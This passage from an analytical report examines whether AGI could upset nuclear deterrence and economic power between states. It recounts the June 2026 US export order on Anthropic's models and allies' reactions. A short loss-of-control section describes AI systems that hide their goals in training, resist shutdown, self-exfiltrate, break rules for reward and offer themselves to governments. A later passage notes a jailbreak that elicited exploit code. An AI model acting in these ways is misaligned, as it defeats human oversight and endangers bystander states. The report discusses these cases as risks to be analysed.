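A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much depends on reliability. Let V be the value to the attacker of disarming its opponent, π the probability that the strike works, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of launching it. The attacker breaks even when

πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, or V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

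Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If the strike has a 50% chance of working, the prize must be worth at least 102 to justify it. At 90%, the minimum falls to about 12, and at 99% to about 2. Deterrence can therefore remain strong while an attacker's chance of success rises from poor to fair, then collapse as success becomes nearly certain.

The same model assumes that the first state to reach AGI and keep control of it will dominate everyone else in every domain, so nobody can threaten to retaliate. Fearon disputes this assumption.

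### Fearon's reply

Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not give its owner a reliable first strike or defence, unless it could control people's minds. In Fearon's view, people who assume a superintelligence could have any power that physics permits can invent endless threats that no policy could meet. It is more useful to ask what a superintelligence would struggle to do.

The first obstacle is complexity. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried warheads at almost the same moment, using thousands of sensors, missiles and people, any of which could fail. For example, if a strike had 200 independent steps and each had a 99% chance of working, it would succeed only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed 82% of the time. On the figures above, even those odds would require a prize worth about 23.

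The attacker could not find out the true probability either, because nobody can rehearse destroying another country's arsenal. An air-traffic system is just as complex, but its engineers can learn from each day's flights. AI might improve simulations of a nuclear attack, but they would still rest on many untested assumptions. If advisers promised a president a 99% chance of success, the president would have no good way to check the figure.

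The defender can also make itself unpredictable by choosing at random. If a general tosses a coin in private to choose between attack routes, even a superintelligence cannot predict the choice. Submarine captains and missile crews can choose their hiding places the same way, and decoys make the search harder. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data might be computationally intractable however good the computer. Geist's claim depends on which problems are hard to compute, and researchers can be wrong about that, but Fearon's broader point that the attacker would lack the necessary information does not depend on Geist's claim.

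A perfect missile defence would not prevent every nuclear attack, because bombs can be delivered in other ways. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into the United States every year, and Fearon sees no reason why a state could not smuggle in small nuclear devices. It could also leave them on the seabed. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly out of concern about American missile defences. If submarines became easy to find at sea, the nuclear powers could move them into large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, out of reach of an enemy's anti-submarine forces.

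A cyberattack on nuclear command systems would face similar problems. Governments already keep these systems partly separate from other networks and could separate them further, using paper code tables for messages that must go by radio. Even a successful attack would disrupt communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

North Korea is Fearon's best example of how little it takes to deter a much stronger state. Its population is 7% of America's and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, a state that weak would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, can neither safely invade North Korea nor make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually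 wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un would probably accept more risk to stay in power than any foreign government would to remove him. An American superintelligence would make the United States richer and better armed without reducing how much Kim values his own survival.

This is a strong argument against expecting a reliable first strike, and nothing in the 2026 cyber evidence comes close to refuting it. Its main weakness is timing. Fearon expects a threatened state to take countermeasures, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade, and that the first submarine of the new Columbia class will take about eleven years to build. Decoys and random patrol routes would be quicker, but if AI compressed decades of weapons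 research into a few years, a slow defender might be exposed for part of that time. The calculation also assumes that launchers fail independently, when a flaw in software that all of a country's launchers share could disable them together. Thoroughly separating launchers from other networks would therefore matter more than having many of them.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, relay the more basic objection that guessing whether a superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain, but it gives a defence ministry no reason to think any particular attack would work, and the attacker's leaders would be guessing too.

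The countermeasures are also dangerous. Unauthorised people could get hold of warheads hidden in foreign cities, and a missile that accepts no orders after launch cannot be recalled. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state falling behind might automate its launch decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. They also warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon accepts that mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned attack.

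### States that Fearon's reply does not cover

Fearon's conclusion applies to states with well-protected nuclear forces. A smaller arsenal gives an attacker fewer targets to find and destroy. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on four submarines and normally has only one on patrol. Finding that submarine is extremely difficult today, but an attacker would have to solve only that one difficult problem rather than thousands. If a strike needed only five things to go right, each with a 99% chance, it would succeed about 95% of the time. North Korea, which Fearon uses to show how easy deterrence is, also has a small arsenal and depends mostly on land-based launchers. Its deterrent would be among the first to fail if AI became very good at finding mobile missiles.

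Most states have no nuclear weapons. Japan, Germany and Canada rely on American ones, but in Fearon's auction the United States has to risk its own cities for its allies' interests. If China had superintelligence, these allies would have to consider whether the United States would still take that risk. If the United States had it, American nuclear weapons would not protect them from American pressure. Countries such as Brazil and Vietnam have no nuclear-armed protector. A non-nuclear government that found Fearon convincing might reasonably conclude that it needed a bomb, and Fearon expects AGI to make nuclear weapons somewhat easier to acquire.

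Nuclear weapons are also of little use against smaller acts of coercion. Fearon says a nuclear state can resist threats "on sufficiently important matters". But France would hardly threaten nuclear war over a failed payments system or a dispute about taxing technology companies, so a leading state could apply a good deal of pressure without provoking a nuclear threat.

### Manipulating other societies

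To control another country's politics, a leading state would need a system that persuades people better than their own politicians and friends, enough knowledge of the society to target it well, and a way to reach millions of people. Much of this may already exist. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. American and Chinese companies run the largest social networks.

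Steering an electorate is much harder than persuading individuals, because many messages compete for voters' attention. Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could make a large majority believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more distrust and division instead. Division might be enough for a rival's purposes, since a government whose citizens cannot agree on basic facts will find it hard to raise money for defence or hold firm in a negotiation. Ordinary methods were enough to cause a political crisis in Romania, where the constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok.

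Mass propaganda leaves traces that researchers can find, but manipulation of a few officials might not. Fearon admits to having no answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons, but doubts that nuclear deterrence would then be among the country's five biggest problems.

### Accidents and loss of control

A leading state could also do great harm by accident. Developers train AI partly by rewarding the behaviour they want, but they do not fully know what goals produce that behaviour. A system could therefore behave well in training and pursue something else afterwards. Many researchers think that a highly capable system would seek resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state that loses control of such a system endangers all the others. The system could copy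 itself over the internet into data centres in countries that had no part in building it.

Current models already give some cause for concern. Rendall and colleagues cite August 2026 reports of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They also quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an escaped superintelligence might send its code to governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", promising to help them dominate the world. A weak state could then end up helping the system.

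Bystanders have suffered from other countries' cyberweapons before, most notably when two computer worms spread around the world in 2017. WannaCry used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency and disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russia, was aimed at Ukraine but cost companies around the world, including some in Russia, billions of dollars. Unlike those worms, which followed fixed instructions, an AI agent could change its methods as defenders responded.

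A state could also struggle to tell who was responsible for an attack. RAND ran an exercise in which players advised an American president after a global cyberattack. The players did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it until about a week later in the game. A government with weaker intelligence services might take longer to find out, and could blame a hostile neighbour in the meantime.

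Leading states and bystanders can agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about whether to take the risk. Suppose a project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would mean a loss of 1,000 units for every country, while success would bring the leading state 100 units and a bystander 10. The leading state's expected gain is 95 minus 50, or 45, while the bystander expects to lose about 40. The leading state would accept a risk of up to about 9%, and the bystander only about 1%. The gap would narrow if the leading state shared more of the benefits, but the bystander would still have no say in the decision.

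AI could also contribute to a nuclear accident whose effects crossed borders. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep a human "in the loop" for launch decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they have not agreed on definitions or on a way to hold each other to account. Fearon worries more about biological weapons. If a widely available model helped individuals design and release deadly pathogens, some of the world's eight billion people would try, and an epidemic could reach countries that had never had access to the model.

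Other governments can do little to prevent such accidents. Britain can test some leading American models, and any country can prepare for an epidemic or make sure its hospitals and power stations can run without the internet. But the companies and governments that lead the field make the most important decisions, such as how fast to train a system and when to stop.

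## Fears of economic decline and dependence

Explosive economic growth was also on Mueller's list of what AGI might give its owner. Growth of that kind could leave other countries weaker without anyone attacking them. Governments that fear this may have any of four things in mind:

- the leading country grows much faster than they do
- profits and tax revenue move abroad as foreign AI replaces local workers
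- the leader stops needing the goods and workers they supply
- a foreign supplier can cut off a service they have come to rely on.

Economic decline and dependence can happen separately. A country might grow rich by using American AI and still risk losing access to it, while another might have secure access but lose its main export industry.

### Faster growth in the leading country

If the leading country's economy grew by 20% a year and every other economy grew by 2%, after ten years the leader's would be 6.2 times its original size and the others 1.2 times theirs. The ratio between them would have grown about fivefold. The 20% rate is illustrative, since no large economy has ever grown that fast for a decade.

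*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts the American share of world output at about 25% and the combined share of the EU and Switzerland at 18%. At the growth rates above, the American share would reach 63% after ten years and the European share would halve to 9%, even though the European economy would have grown by 22%. If both spent the same share of their income on defence, the American military budget would rise from 1.4 to 7 times the European one. A defence ministry would be unhappy with this outcome even if the finance ministry were content with the growth.

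Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of the United States coming to produce 99% of world output. This would take about 35 years if the American economy grew at 20% a year and the rest of the world's grew at 2%. It would take about 16 years if the American economy grew at 45% a year, the rate in a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do all human work.

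Most published estimates are far lower. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, collects nine. The lowest is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American output by 0.9 to 1.6% over ten years. Goldman Sachs expects a 7% rise in world output, and a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements expects a rise of 20 to 45% in the United States. All of these figures except Hanson's are total increases spread over years, so even 45% adds less than four percentage points to annual growth. The leader in the illustration ends up about 400% larger than it would have been with 2% annual growth.

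Acemoglu's low figure is the product of a few numbers, which Cerutti and colleagues set out. He assumes that about 20% of work, measured by wages, is exposed to AI, and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. He also assumes that AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by 27%. Labour is only a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving on them is about 14%, which gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.7% across all work. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel use the same method but assume that 60% of tasks are exposed, half of those are worth automating and the saving on labour is 40%. They get 6.8%, about ten times as high.

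Most of that difference comes from assumptions about how much work AI can profitably do. Acemoglu's look dated because they rest on judgements from 2023 and 2024, when models could not complete long tasks by themselves. The Council of Economic Advisers makes a weaker objection, suggesting that AI investment, which added 1.3% to American GDP at an annual rate in early 2025, already seems to rule out the lowest estimates. This is weaker because a new data centre counts towards GDP even if it never makes anyone more productive.

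### Estimates of the gap between countries

Cerutti and colleagues provide the most detailed estimate of how unevenly the gains could fall. They take a benchmark productivity gain and scale it for each region:

regional gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) ÷ (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access.

Exposure is the share of employment in occupations that AI could affect most. It is 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access equals one if a region can get the technology freely. The three are multiplied, so a country with half the benchmark's exposure, half its preparedness and the same access would get a quarter of its productivity gain. The researchers put these gains into a model of the world economy in which investment, trade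 and prices respond.

| Region | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging Latin America, Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging Asia, central Asia and Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every region gains. In the high case, the ratio of the American economy to the European one rises by about 1% over ten years, and its ratio to the low-income economies rises by less than 3%. Both increases are far short of fivefold. A German minister who read only this paper would have little reason to fear American AI.

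Other studies measure the conditions for divergence without predicting its size. *The Next Great Divergence*, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) in December 2025, reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But in some rich countries two in three people use it, compared with about 5% in many poor ones. UNDP warns that unequal readiness and adoption could widen the gaps between countries. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*, from the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, found that 100 companies, most of them American or Chinese, account for about 40% of the world's corporate research and development.

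The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one in which the Industrial Revolution put some countries far ahead of the rest. It compares countries on investment, model performance and use. Private investors put more than $470 billion into American AI between 2013 and 2024, and roughly $50 billion into AI in the EU. The EU's share of world output, adjusted for differences in prices, fell from 27% in 1980 to 14% in 2025. Much of that fall reflects growth in Asia, but European governments are still judging AI after decades of relative decline.

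### Profits and taxes that move abroad

Suppose a European insurer pays its claims staff €1 million a year, and the government takes 40% of that in income tax and social contributions. The insurer replaces them all with an American AI service that costs €200,000. Its profits rise by €800,000, and a 25% tax on the increase brings in €200,000, half of what the government used to collect.

If the claims staff find equally good jobs, the country is €800,000 a year better off. If they never work again, it is €200,000 a year worse off, the amount it now pays the American supplier, and the government has to support them. A supplier with no competitors might charge €900,000. The tax on the insurer's extra profit would then be only €25,000, and the country could lose up to €900,000. The danger therefore depends on whether displaced workers find new jobs and how much the supplier can charge.

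In December 2025 the IMF and the University of Virginia brought together about 50 IMF staff and outside experts to discuss what would happen if AI spread slowly or very quickly. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports the experts' view that the loss of labour taxes would be most acute in countries that mainly consume AI services rather than produce them. Higher corporate taxes might replace only part of the revenue, because companies can move their profits and countries compete to attract them. These are judgements rather than model results, but they identify a gap in the earlier IMF paper by Cerutti and colleagues. Its model has no foreign ownership or explicit unemployment, so it cannot show profits leaving a country or workers remaining unemployed. Europeans might therefore keep noticeably less than the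 4.4% in the table.

Governments with large debts could be in trouble even earlier. If investors expect AI to bring rapid growth, they may demand higher interest rates before the growth arrives, so these governments would pay more interest while their tax revenue was still flat or falling. Barhoumi and colleagues add that current interest rates give little sign that investors expect such growth soon.

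### Losing bargaining power

Countries get some of their influence from being useful to other countries. A government that supplies workers, manufactured goods or a large market can threaten to withhold them, and its partners usually have a reason to keep it prosperous. If AI and robots did the same work cheaply in the leading country, that threat would lose its force. Access to the European market would also matter less to American companies in the growth illustration, since Europe's share of world output would have halved.

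The United States already depends less on trade than most of its partners. In the data Cerutti and colleagues use, its exports equal about 11% of its output, compared with 23% for other advanced economies and 33% for low-income countries. Experts at an IMF workshop expected robots to bring some manufacturing back to rich countries, which would make it harder for other countries to grow richer through exports, as South Korea and China did. They also thought rich countries would probably want fewer migrants, and many poor countries rely on the money that migrants send home.

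Losing export industries could make some developing countries poorer in absolute terms, even without superintelligence or any hostile act. Cerutti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cristian Alonso and others in which better robots raise output in advanced economies but can lower it in developing ones, especially if the robots replace unskilled workers. Bangladesh depends largely on clothing exports, so cheap sewing robots threaten its economy more than a model that can prove theorems does.

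Some countries would gain influence, at least for a time. Data centres need electricity, and chips and robots need minerals, so demand might rise for exports from Chile, Australia and the Gulf states. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that competition for these supplies could increase geopolitical tension. Countries that control chokepoints in chip production, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, would keep their influence only until the leading state could produce substitutes at home, which AI might help it do.

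### Depending on a supplier

Unlike the other fears, the fear of being cut off grows as AI becomes more useful. A country that barely uses foreign AI has little to lose if the service stops. Once a country's banks, hospitals and tax office have reorganised their work around it, they may have let go of the people who could do the work without it. Losing the service would then leave the country worse off than if it had never adopted AI, at least until it could hire and train replacements.

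None of the main estimates measures the danger of suddenly losing access to frontier AI. Cerutti and colleagues model limited access by halving the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China. Output in those countries after ten years is then about one percentage point lower than with full access. But this scenario describes countries that never fully get the technology, which is much less disruptive than losing it suddenly. It also leaves rich American allies with full access, which the US order of June 2026 showed they cannot take for granted.

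A supplier's government can benefit from this dependence without cutting anyone off. Ministers considering a digital tax that Washington dislikes will think about what they could lose, even if nobody mentions it. The US Council of Economic Advisers has given them further reason to worry by describing the Trump administration as "establishing global dominance through technology exports". In Walt's terms, this is evidence about the US government's intentions.

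Cutting off foreign customers would also cost the supplier money. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that only 19% of ChatGPT's traffic comes from the United States. American users may well pay more on average, which would make the foreign share of revenue smaller than the foreign share of traffic, but OpenAI would still lose a great deal if it could sell only at home. Its interests therefore differ from those of an American government that wants to use access as leverage. In a serious dispute the government would probably prevail, because it can restrict exports by law.

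### How users abroad could keep much of the gain

Forethought warns of American dominance but also explains how other countries might avoid being left behind, as long as they keep access to frontier AI. AI creates economic value only when combined with things such as factories, physical labour, expert knowledge, supplier relationships and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If AI companies take only a small part of the value, much of the gain should go to people and firms in the countries that use AI.

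How much other countries gain depends on the share that AI companies keep, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose American companies supply all the world's AI, the technology raises world output by 10%, and the gains from using it are spread in proportion to the size of each economy. If the companies keep a fifth of the total gain, income rises by 8% outside the United States and 16% inside it. If they keep three-fifths, the figures are 4% and 28%. In both cases other countries get richer but the United States pulls ahead, so this argument is a better answer to the fear of getting poorer than to the fear of falling behind.

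Past innovations suggest that AI companies could keep only a small share of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with nearly all the rest going to consumers. AI companies might keep more, because few firms can afford to train a frontier model, but for now they have close competitors. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other on Arena, which ranks models by having people vote between their answers. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI implies that voters would prefer its answer about 53% of the time. Its 79-point lead over the Chinese company DeepSeek implies about 61%. Votes on everyday questions are a poor guide to how models perform on difficult research, but most businesses buy AI for fairly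 ordinary work.

Open-weight models also limit what a supplier can charge. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A hospital could run such a model on its own machines, and no foreign company could withdraw it.

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. At the average rate, a task that costs a government $1 million today would cost about $77,000 a year from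 now.

That figure is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Real work also includes checking answers and repeating failed attempts, and those costs may fall more slowly. Roodman and Bye find that prices drop fastest just after a new level of performance appears, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up. That would help a country that can wait a year more than one that needs the best model immediately.

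Falling prices do not necessarily reduce dependence either. Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that falling prices make open models less of a threat to the leading companies, whose own products are becoming better and cheaper. A country could therefore pay very little for AI and still get nearly all of it from the United States. Competition among Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would not help that country if the American government restricted all four.

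### What would make each side right

The prospect of runaway growth depends on how much work still needs people. If AI did half of all tasks for free, but the economy still needed the other half in the same proportion, output would only double, even with all workers moved to the remaining tasks. By the same reasoning, the sixfold expansion in the growth illustration would require machines to take over about five-sixths of all work, much of it physical. The IMF workshop also identified energy shortages, slow-changing organisations and jobs that require a human presence as limits on growth. If these limits persist, the leading country will probably pull ahead slowly enough for others to adapt.

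If AI can also design and run robots, build power plants and speed up its own improvement, those limits could disappear one after another. The moderate estimates do little to show whether this will happen, because the Council of Economic Advisers explicitly excludes AGI, and Cerutti and colleagues base their figures on generative AI used in existing industries. These estimates are reasonable guides to AI as a tool, but a superintelligence might itself provide the expertise and factories that are supposed to keep other countries' share of the gains high.

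The reassuring case also depends on companies selling their best models. At present they earn more by selling them widely, but a company whose AI could invent drugs or run factories better than any customer might earn more by doing so itself. Other countries would then have to compete against the best AI without being able to buy it. Even if companies don't withhold their best models in this way, a model several months old may be adequate for processing insurance claims but useless in a race to patent a new material. The larger this gap in usefulness, or frontier premium, the less reassuring cheap and open alternatives are.

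Governments can watch for some of these changes without access to AI laboratories. Rising prices for the newest models would suggest competition was weakening, especially if older models kept getting cheaper. A steady fall in revenue from labour taxes, with no matching rise in revenue from taxes on profits or consumption, would suggest the gains were going abroad. It would be more worrying if the leading companies stopped selling their strongest systems and began expanding into their customers' industries.

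## The US order of June 2026 and how allies read it

In June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from using the two most capable models made by the American company Anthropic. The order lasted 18 days and offers a rare chance to see how allied governments react when they lose access to frontier AI.

### From restricted release to export controls

Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview since April because of the model's hacking ability. Project Glasswing, the company's programme for approved users, began with roughly 50 organisations, and Anthropic soon tried to add more users, including foreign ones. In mid-April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted a company executive on the plan. Later that month the White House opposed adding about 70 organisations because of concerns about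 security and computing power, according to TNW's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

That opposition did not last. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to 150 more organisations on June 2, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. The Free Press Journal lists India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the new members' home countries. Anthropic also offered the EU access in early June, after weeks of negotiation. Allies therefore had good reason to expect more access.

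An executive order of June 2 also gave them some formal assurance. It asked AI companies to submit new models for voluntary government testing before release and ruled out compulsory licensing.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic placing both under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic would need a licence to supply either model anywhere outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

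### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos, or got round its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

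The other company was Amazon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could write the same exploit.

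Anthropic ran these tests on its own product. But if the results are correct, the order could not have kept this skill from a hostile state, which could have used the Chinese model instead.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) also objected to the principle, arguing that because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt" the release of new frontier models. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required.

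### How the restrictions ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), all of them American. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick warnings of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

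The US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, but did not order it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners". After more government testing, OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9.

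| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | Approved partners | Not released |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody | Not released |
| June 26 | Nobody | Approved US organisations | About 20 approved companies |
| July 1 | Public | Approved US organisations, with talks about foreign partners | Approved companies |
| July 9 | Public | Approved organisations | Public |

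A White House official denied that the government had given OpenAI permission, and said in a later *Scoop* from Axios (2026) that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Yet less than four weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence. A foreign ministry could reasonably conclude that it couldn't rely on the written rules to predict whether it would get the next model.

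Allies learned more from the partial reopening of June 26 than from the closure of June 12, although the closure looked more alarming. The closure also cut off American users, because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Two weeks later, the government could choose who would regain access to Mythos 5 first, and it chose only Americans.

### What allied leaders said and asked for

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, spoke first, on June 14. He blamed nobody for the cut-off and attributed it to relying on too few suppliers. He said countries would be at fault only if they failed to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He linked diversification to Canada's wider effort to depend less on the United States, which buys more than 70% of Canadian exports. At the G7 summit he compared the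 shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. The analogy fits in one respect, since many institutions that rely on the same model could fail at once.

British officials under Keir Starmer spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House for an exemption, and a source close to Donald Trump told a newspaper that there was "zero chance" of one, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Kanishka Narayan, the technology minister, said the ban had direct implications for defence, because the armed forces use the most capable models in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity.

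Emmanuel Macron, the French president, was the most critical. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but described their response as "strictly nationalist", Newsday (2026) reports. He also warned that customers would not buy American models if "you can just flip the switch", according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). That could hurt American AI companies, which have a great many users abroad. But Macron did not name an equally good supplier that Europe could use instead, and the closest alternatives to the leading American models are Chinese.

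Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission was much gentler than Macron. She said it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models safely. She also praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted close coordination with Washington and said that Europe had to catch up.

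These leaders differed mainly in tone. Each wanted access to continue, and several wanted alternatives in case it did not. None of them asked the United States to stop building more powerful models.

### What the Evian summit produced

The leaders met in Evian, France, from June 15 to 17. The idea of a "trusted partners" scheme attracted the most attention. It would let approved countries or companies outside the United States use advanced American models, chiefly to defend their networks. Washington could then keep the models from China while giving allies access that the order would otherwise block.

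The scheme would also have made their access a privilege that Washington could withdraw. A government might still have been unable to test the model even if its banks were trusted partners. Modi's call for broad access fits badly with a list of approved countries. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a gap in capability and cybersecurity between countries with access and those without.

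The leaders did not adopt the scheme in any of the nine statements they issued. One paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) deals with frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks, and ask a group of cyber experts to share more information. The paragraph does not mention access to models.

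In his closing remarks, Macron said that a number of democracies would build a platform over the coming months to set common standards and share information on cybersecurity, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise the work (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*). This was the host's account of a discussion, and the written statement commits the other leaders to much less.

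The hosts had kept expectations low. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) explains that France left out subjects the United States would not engage on, including broad rules for digital technology. Many countries' demand for control over how they use American and Chinese products went unanswered.

"Trusted partners" did return nine days after the summit, in Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5, but there it meant American organisations.

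### Supply, defence or superintelligence?

In their reported remarks on the order, these leaders talked mostly about supply, and none mentioned superintelligence or a decisive American lead. Carney wanted more suppliers, Macron wanted a supplier that would not switch off its service, and von der Leyen wanted European companies to keep using the best products. This is the fear of being cut off that comes with economic dependence.

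The allies also raised military dangers, but not ones posed by the United States. Narayan worried that British forces might lack capable models, and Macron wanted to keep frontier systems away from authoritarian governments. In Glenn Snyder's terms, the allies feared abandonment. They wanted the newest models back on sale, whereas a government that feared attack or domination by an American superintelligence would have had reason to welcome anything that slowed its developers.

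The reaction closest to a fear of domination came from the French parliament. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, the questioner said Washington was using cybersecurity as cover for "une stratégie de domination" and predicted that countries that mastered AI models would hold one of the keys to power for the rest of the century. Strategists describe a decisive lead in similar terms, but a parliamentary question does not commit the French government.

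Public silence is weak evidence of what leaders believe in private. Trump was present, and The National reports that Europeans were expected to avoid his feud with Anthropic and lobby instead for trusted-partner status. A leader who privately feared an American superintelligence would have had good reason not to say so while seeking that status.

The order was clear evidence that Washington could cut off its allies overnight, but much weaker evidence that it would do so to pressure them. Suppose an allied government had put the chance that Washington would use access as leverage at 20%, and thought such an order 60% likely if Washington had that intention and 40% likely if it did not. Its estimate should then rise only to 27%, because a security scare or a quarrel with one company would also explain the order fairly well.

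The episode is an even weaker guide to how states would react to a decisive lead. Fable 5 was a commercial product with close substitutes. TNW reports that British hospitals and financial firms had built it into their work, but it had been on sale for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it. Many people expected the ban to be short, and British insiders correctly predicted that Trump would lift it for everyone rather than make exceptions. A state facing a decisive lead would have no substitute to buy and little reason to expect a reversal, and it might be in danger even if the leader kept selling it models. Allies that responded to an 18-day interruption by asking for access might respond differently to that danger.

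### Whether the alarm lasted

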